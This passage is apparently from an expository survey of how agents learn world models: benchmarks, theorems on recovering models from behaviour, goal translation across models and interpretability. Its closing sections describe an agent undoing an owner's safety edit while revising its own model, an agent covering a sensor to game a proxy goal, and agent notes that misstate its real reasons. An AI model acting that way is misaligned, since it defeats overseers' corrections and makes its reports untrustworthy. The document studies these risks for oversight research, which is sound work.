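Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people and tested five language models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3. People outscored every model in every environment and on all three challenges. The researchers describe the human scores as near-optimal and report that the models often failed. More expensive models did steadily better in 25 of the 43 environments but not in the other 18.

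The comparison favours people, though. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores to represent an engaged participant. On a pass-or-fail problem, people therefore count as successful if roughly a quarter of them passed. Each model had a single attempt. People do outperform the models by this measure, but the gap would probably be smaller against a typical person, and newer models might do better.

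The exploration records show more about what went wrong. About an eighth of the distinct actions people used were resets, and another eighth were waiting to see what would happen. Resets and waiting together made up less than 7% of every model's distinct actions, and Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 environments. People also tended to repeat much the same actions after a reset as before it, as one would to check whether an effect is reliable. The models mostly clicked and moved. In the challenges, they sometimes identified an observation that contradicted a rule they had learned, but used the rule anyway.

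### Unknown rules, unknown goals and two scores for one model

WorldTest eventually gives the agent a task, but in ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games from the section on programs, the agent also has to discover the goal. Its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people. The scores reported in that section all came from the public games.

The ARC Prize Foundation verifies scores on hidden games, all of which people can solve. In the April 2026 revision of its paper *ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model, 0.50%. In July, the foundation's results page for Claude Opus 5 listed a score of 30.16%. On 3 September, its page for GPT-6 Astra listed 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter.

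Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Both scores come from the same model on the same day, so the 37-point difference isn't progress over time. A game produces a long record of screens and actions, and the software around the model selects which parts the model sees. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for managing this record. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models. The 99.9% score measures Astra together with OpenAI's memory design.

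Either score can be evidence that the system learned how unfamiliar games work, but not that the agent decided for itself how to organise its memory, which is part of choosing a state. People at ARC Prize made that choice in one case and people at OpenAI in the other. A better test of that ability would give the agent only a blank file and let it work out how to keep records.

### How people and agents correct their mistakes

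A score also doesn't show how a player arrived at its model. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to think aloud while playing the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They collected 144 successful playthroughs from 64 people and compared them with the published records of language-model agents. The table uses 119 successful runs by agents with three harnesses, including OPINE-World.

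| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong conclusions about a rule that the player later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |
| Failed plans from which the player recovered | 916 of 1,002 | 728 of 822 |
| Playthroughs with a rough description of a rule that left details open | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Share of information-seeking actions without any hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Average number of actions between a rule's first effect and its recognition | 90.8 | 24.4 |

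People and agents both corrected about three quarters of their wrong conclusions. One person believed that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then discovered that clicking its white end was enough. Another expected a pattern to teleport the character to a certain place. When the character landed somewhere else, this person went back over the earlier moves and suggested that the character's size might matter.

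Agents reached many more wrong conclusions than people, but this may not mean that they understood less. Agents write their beliefs down in notes and code, where researchers can check them, while people leave many of theirs unspoken. Agents recognised rules after fewer actions than people, but the instructions had told people to prioritise explaining their thoughts over finishing quickly.

Humans and agents differed more clearly in how precisely they described the rules. Half of the human playthroughs contained a rough description such as "the enemy follows my path", with no mention of how far behind it stays. Agents more often recorded exact quantities. One wrote down the five rows an enemy patrolled and the eight moves a round trip took. An exact rule is easier to program and test, but a rough one can be enough for a plan and needs less revision if a detail turns out to be wrong.

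Agents seem more willing to revise their rules here than they were on AutumnBench, where they often kept using a rule after seeing it fail. The models here were newer and had harnesses that stored and checked their beliefs. The comparison includes only successful playthroughs, so it leaves out any mistake that kept a player from finishing. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, did much of the labelling. The researchers checked 100 of its judgements about when a player recognised a rule and agreed with 97.

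### Reading a model off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have a model of its world if it is good at a wide enough range of goals with many steps. Anyone who can set such an agent's goals and watch its choices can work out how its world behaves. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that an agent can behave intelligently without a model, because it can consult the world directly.

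Suppose the box's motor sometimes slips, so pressing the second button in the middle of the track moves the cart with probability 0.7. We offer the agent two ways to succeed. If it presses the first button first, it must then try the second button from the middle ten times, and the cart must move at most six times. If it starts with the second button, the cart must move more than six times in the ten tries. The second way has a 65% chance of success, so a competent agent starts with the second button. If we raise the dividing line from six to seven, the first way has a 62% chance, and the agent switches. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7, which we get from the agent's first press alone, without looking inside it.

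The theorem covers any agent whose chance of reaching each goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If p is the true probability that an action leads to a certain result, the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 if n is 100 and 0.007 if n is 10,000. Even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible, the error is at most 0.02 at 10,000 steps. For rare events, though, a small absolute error can still be large compared with the probability itself. Richens and colleagues also prove that no such bound holds for an agent that only optimizes for the next step, because its choices can be perfect without revealing any of the probabilities.

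The proof assumes a world with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the complete state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. The box violates these assumptions if its wheel wears down or if nobody recharges its battery. In a small experiment, the researchers trained agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. The recovered models still had a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

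*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. Cifuentes also finds that simpler goals are enough. For example, we could have an agent choose between several successes in a row and a single failure. If a perfect agent prefers three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes, then the probability of success, p, satisfies p³ ≥ 1 − p ≥ p⁴. These two choices put p between 0.68 and 0.72.

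The extension to worlds that the agent can't fully see is harder to interpret. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can reach one without noticing. It can wander at random with no time limit, and only its first action requires knowledge of the probabilities. The result might be false if the agent were penalized for taking too long. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it might not need to know the hidden states.

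The orbit network is compatible with the theorem, since it pursued no goals and had a single prediction task. The theorem also has little bearing on who chose the model, because the tester supplies the list of states and phrases every goal in terms of it. The recovered model therefore uses the tester's features, whatever features the agent uses. Richens and colleagues add that they prove only that the agent's behaviour contains the information in this model, which the agent might not use to plan.

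### Checking who made the choices

To find out how much an agent chose for itself, a tester can start by recording who made each of the seven choices from the first section. In AutumnBench, the models received the grid as rows of colour names, so people had chosen what the observations measured. The actions included "left" and "right", names that suggest what the actions do. The testers also told the models the kind of challenge beforehand, which could influence what a model tried to learn. The models chose their actions, their resets, when to stop exploring and what to write about the rules.

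Such a list shows who made each choice but not how much it mattered. To find that out, testers can remove the designers' choices one at a time and see whether the agent still succeeds. Rodionov did this for the requirements to write, simplify and check a program. Other researchers did something similar when they removed the curiosity prompt on the island or OPINE-World's table of counts. Testing seven choices this way takes eight versions of an agent, including the original, while testing every combination would take 128. But removing one choice at a time can miss choices that depend on each other, such as an agent's variables and the rules that connect them.

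A tester can also easily leave something off the list. The folder that Rodionov gave to the verification variant contained a program that carries out a plan and stops at the first wrong prediction. No prompt mentioned the program, but the agent could find and use it. A tester who read only the prompts would have credited the agent with an idea that a person had supplied.

Shuffling the sensor channels and action labels tests for assumptions that nobody wrote down. Let π be a fixed reordering of the channels and σ a fixed reordering of the actions. If the agent relies only on the readings, then what it learns from the shuffled box should match what it learns from the original:

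p̂_shuffled(π(o′) | π(h), σ(a)) ≈ p̂(o′ | h, a)

Here h is the history, with its actions relabelled as well, and o′ is the next observation. The box's six channels and three actions allow 720 × 6 = 4,320 versions, but a tester would need to try only a sample of them. Pierce's critter should pass because it works out the layout of its sensors from their readings. A network that divides images into patches would probably do much worse if someone scrambled the pixels, since its designers assumed that neighbouring pixels belong together.

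Researchers have run partial versions of this check. Pierce gave the robot a different drive and got the same two controls, Heins and colleagues changed the colours and shapes in AXIOM's games, and Rodionov hid the games' names. A complete shuffle would be most revealing for language-model agents, which may assume that an action called "left" moves something left. They could still use some prior knowledge after the shuffle, for example to guess that a slowly falling number is a battery level, whichever channel it appears in.

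The remaining check is to test the agent in an environment newer than its training data, so it can't have read about it. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games serve a similar purpose, as do the AutumnBench problems that Warrier and colleagues keep private. The island was an accidental example, because even its designers didn't know that a throw in mid-jump would go higher.

But a new game can still resemble familiar ones. In the think-aloud study, one agent compared a game to peg solitaire and another likened a game to the electronic puzzle Lights Out. Agents correctly identified 7% to 11% of the rules before those rules first took effect, compared with 4% for people. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend games whose rules contradict what players expect. They point to Mars, a 2024 benchmark that changes the terrain, the behaviour of characters and the order of tasks in a survival game. A comparable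 version of the box might have a cart that moves left only after two presses of the right-hand button, a rule an agent would be unlikely to guess from what people have written about carts.

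## What people can read and control in a model they did not design

People state goals and safety checks in their own concepts. The owner of the box might want the cart to stay off the last fifth of the track because the wood there is cracked. This instruction needs a variable for position, which AXIOM would have because its designers built it in. An agent that chose its own features might have only "position plus brightness" and "position minus brightness", or just the two states "at the lamp" and "elsewhere". An agent can also start with the right variable and lose it later. Hutter's search merges two states if that improves its score, even when an instruction depends on the difference between them.

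Designers can avoid this problem by stating the goal in raw observations, which stay the same whatever model the agent adopts. AIXI, for example, maximises a reward signal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its surroundings, and the signal is only a proxy for them. For example, an agent told to keep the light reading low might cover the sensor.

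### Carrying a goal over to a new model

An ontological crisis, in de Blanc's terms, occurs when an agent has a goal defined over the states of one model and then adopts a better model with different states. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

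De Blanc's solution covers models with a finite number of hidden states and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. It uses a table φ, which gives the probability that each new state corresponds to each old one. The value of a new state s is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(old state | s) · U_old(old state)

To find φ, the agent also needs a second table that translates old states into new ones. With a good pair of tables, either model can simulate the other. For example, the agent can translate a new state into old ones, apply an action in the old model and translate the result back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. Translated states should also produce the same sensor readings. A program adjusts both tables to minimize the total mismatch.

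De Blanc tested this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent starts with a four-cell model of the corridor and then learns that there are five cells. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The new right-hand end got a value of 1 and every other cell got 0, as the goal requires.

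Problems can arise, for example, when the agent's old model of the box has two states, left and right, and its new model has three.

| State | After the first button | After the second button | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old: left | Left | Right | Dark |
| Old: right | Left | Right | Bright |
| New: 1 | 1 | 2 | Dark |
| New: 2 | 1 | 3 | Bright half of the time |
| New: 3 | 2 | 3 | Bright |

State 1 clearly corresponds to left and state 3 to right, while state 2 fits both equally well. If we swap left and right throughout the table, and also swap the two buttons and the two light readings, both models stay the same, so their structure gives no reason to prefer either match for state 2. De Blanc's total is lowest when φ splits state 2 evenly between left and right. If right is worth 1 and left is worth 0, state 2 is therefore worth 0.5.

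This number comes from the symmetry of the models and is not evidence of what the owner wanted. "Right" could have meant "at the right wall", which makes the middle worth 0, or "anywhere away from the left wall", which makes it worth 1. These meanings were equivalent in the old model, but the agent now has to act on one of them. Suppose the cart is at the left wall, the battery has enough charge for one press, and each press carries a penalty of 0.2. The agent should press the second button if the middle is worth 0.5 or 1, and wait if it is worth 0.

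The corridor had a similar tie, but it did no harm because both old inner cells had value 0. A person could therefore check φ for new states split between old states with different values, and decide those cases by hand.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. De Blanc suggests that, in practice, programmers could define the goal on one model they understand and have it translated to all the other candidates before turning the agent on. But this requires a list of candidates, so someone has to prescribe the model family. An agent that writes its own Python programs would need a new translation every time it changed its state.

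### Finding a person's concept in a learned model

De Blanc's method also needs an old model that the agent can run. Often the only such model is in the owner's head, and the owner can provide only labeled examples. Researchers then commonly train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the owner's labels from the numbers inside the agent's network.

Several features may fit the same examples. Suppose the owner labels 100 snapshots of the box by whether the cart is on the cracked part of the track. One feature tracks the cart's position and another tracks the light reading, and both separate the snapshots perfectly. If the bulb burns out, a safety check based on the light will report sound wood even when the cart is on the crack. More examples help only if the features give different results on some of them, and the owner may not think to include snapshots with a broken bulb.

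The search would be easier if capable learners tended to form the same concepts as people. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that they do, which he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most details of a system have little effect on anything far away, so a small summary of the system is enough to predict its distant effects. For example, a thermometer across the room responds to the temperature of a gas and not to the path of each molecule. If the world determines which summaries are useful, different learners should arrive at similar ones.

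Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a related argument in 2024. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. Fewer representations will work for a network that has to do many tasks well. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the prediction to people. If brains share this representation, then the representations in larger and more competent models should also resemble brain activity more closely.

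### Do the models really converge?

In one test, Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to its own according to a language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both lists. The overlap was larger for better language models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

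In the strongest challenge, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks describe each input with more numbers, which raises the similarity expected by chance. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a high score by chance is more likely.

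To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. If τ is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, and 1 is the highest possible score, the corrected score is

max(0, (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ))

For example, a small model might score 0.6 with a τ of 0.2, and a large one 0.7 with a τ of 0.4. Both have a corrected score of 0.5, so the apparent improvement disappears.

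Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score that compares the similarities between all the inputs at once. Its correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for the overlap between lists of ten neighbours stayed near 0.85. Chance affects this measure much less, since random lists would share only about 1% of their entries. They conclude that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are, and present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis.

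*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that these scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the results don't settle how to interpret the weaker global similarity. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction can remove a real trend. When researchers correct the best match over all layers, the chance level of that best match grows with the number of directions in which the features vary. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, halfway through the language model or at its end, the corrected trend kept its sign. They consider global convergence an open question.

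*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also objects that similar representations don't establish a single reality behind them. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they agreed mostly in how they processed their input, and most strongly on problems where their reasoning failed. Untrained models were more alike (a CKA similarity score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data.

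These studies make it plausible that large networks trained on human pictures and text will represent the same things as similar. This would help an owner who can point to examples and say "more like these". It would help less with "stay at least a fifth of the track away from the wall", which depends on distances. The networks also learned from material that people had selected and described, so the match between them is weak evidence about an agent that has seen only six unlabelled channels. Vafa's team found that a network could predict orbits almost perfectly without Newton's concept of force.

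### Reading features in models of proteins and cells

Even if an agent's concepts differ from ours, researchers may be able to extract and interpret them afterwards. This is difficult because a network can represent more concepts than it has units, with each unit contributing to several. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting the network's internal list of numbers x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

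where each dᵢ is a direction from a large learned dictionary, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training keeps most of the fᵢ at zero, so only a few features describe any one input.

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied this method to ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences. They expanded the 320 units in each layer of a small version into 10,420 features and compared them with 433 known biological concepts, such as binding sites. Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a concept, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 of the original units in a layer matched one, covering 15 concepts. When they shuffled the network's weights, no features matched these concepts, so the matches depended on what ESM-2 had learned.

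A feature can match a known concept without being the same as it. One feature became active at only two positions in each example of a protein region hundreds of positions long, so it found 1.1% of the region when counted by position. Simon and Zou counted it as finding the whole region each time, which gave it a perfect score. This is reasonable for a detector, but anyone who used the feature to mark the region's boundaries would get them wrong. The known concepts also label less than 20% of the features across the layers. Some of the others may represent new biology, and *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes using such features to generate hypotheses.

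Similar work on cells has been less encouraging. Geneformer and scGPT are networks trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells each. Researchers hoped to learn which genes control which others from the networks' attention weights, which determine how much a network's description of one gene draws on another. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this against experiments in which biologists suppressed one gene at a time and measured which others changed.

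The score is the chance that a gene that changed ranks above one that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. In one cell type, Geneformer's attention scored 0.704 and simple correlation between the genes' activity scored 0.703. Ranking genes by how much their activity varies, without considering the suppressed gene, scored 0.881. In retinal cells, attention scored higher than correlation, 0.748 to 0.658, but variance again scored higher than both.

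Kendiukhov also switched off parts of the attention mechanism. Switching off the 50 parts that best matched known gene regulation made no significant difference to the score, while switching off 20 random parts lowered it slightly. A person reading the network would have concluded that those 50 parts represented gene regulation, yet the predictions barely depended on them.

Attention may be the wrong place to look, so Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, applied sparse autoencoders to the same two networks. In Geneformer, 52.4% of the 82,525 features matched a known biological category. Switching off a feature typically disturbed predictions about the matching genes more than twice as much as predictions about others, so the features influenced the network's output. But suppressing a regulatory gene produced a feature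 response specific to its known targets for only 3 of 48 such genes. Training the autoencoder on cells from several tissues raised this to 5, which suggests that the network lacked the regulatory knowledge, rather than that the researchers failed to find it.

Sparse autoencoders did well on cell models as well as protein models by the test Simon and Zou used, which is whether features match known categories. The cell models failed a harder test of whether the features reflected causes. These results therefore don't show that sparse autoencoders work for proteins and fail for cells. The cell models were trained mostly on observations of cells, much like an agent that sees a recording of the box without the button presses. Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability methods generally describe the model and not the world.

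### Which kinds of model people can inspect and edit

How much a person can see and change also depends on the form of the model.

| Form | What a person can read | How a person can change it | What can mislead the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural features, as in DreamerV3 | Some features, with a probe or sparse autoencoder | Retrain the network, or strengthen and weaken single features | A label may fit only the cases someone tested |
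| Mixture components, as in AXIOM | Named properties of objects and the rules for their movement | Change or delete a component | One behaviour may depend on many components |
| Programs | Every rule | Rewrite a line | The agent may not rely on the program |
| Text notes | Every sentence | Rewrite or delete a sentence | Notes may be false, vague or incomplete |

Holtman (2021) points out in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* that people may want to edit a machine's model so that it makes decisions as if certain facts were different, for instance to treat customers as if it did not know their gender. A neural network stores a fact such as "the floor is made of wood" across a huge set of numbers, and in 2021 no reliable tool could find and change them all. Holtman considered models in the form of causal graphs, which show which variables affect which, easier to edit.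 Sparse autoencoders have since made it possible to adjust single features, and Simon and Zou used them to steer which protein sequences ESM-2 predicted. Adjusting a feature is still far from guaranteeing that the whole fact has changed.

If the model is a program, the owner of the box could protect the cracked wood by changing one number. The line `max(0, min(10, x + move))` puts the right wall at 10. If the owner changed the 10 to 8, the agent would plan as if the track ended before the crack. But an agent that revises its own model may undo the change. Its log contains moves between 8 and 10, so the next replay would produce mismatches, and the agent would restore the 10 to fix them. The restriction therefore has to go somewhere the agent does not revise, such as a separate check on its actions, and that check also needs a variable for position.

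Some models are easy to read because people supplied the vocabulary. They did this directly in AXIOM, and indirectly where language models learned names such as `wall` and `door` from human code. An agent that began with unlabelled channels and no human data could write an equally exact program whose variables nobody recognises.

Readable models may also leave out what drives the agent. In Lehmann and colleagues' comparison of policies, the best-scoring one had programs that predicted few screen changes correctly, so much of what guided the agents was probably outside those programs. Notes have the same weakness. An agent based on a language model might correctly note that the right wall's wood is cracked and give that as its reason for avoiding the wall, when it would have avoided the wall anyway out of a habit from its training.

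People can test whether a note affects an agent's behaviour by changing the note and seeing whether the behaviour changes, as Cloos and colleagues did with the island agents. But this test can't detect influences that were never in the notes, such as preferences from the language model's training, and deleting sentences from the notes would not remove them.
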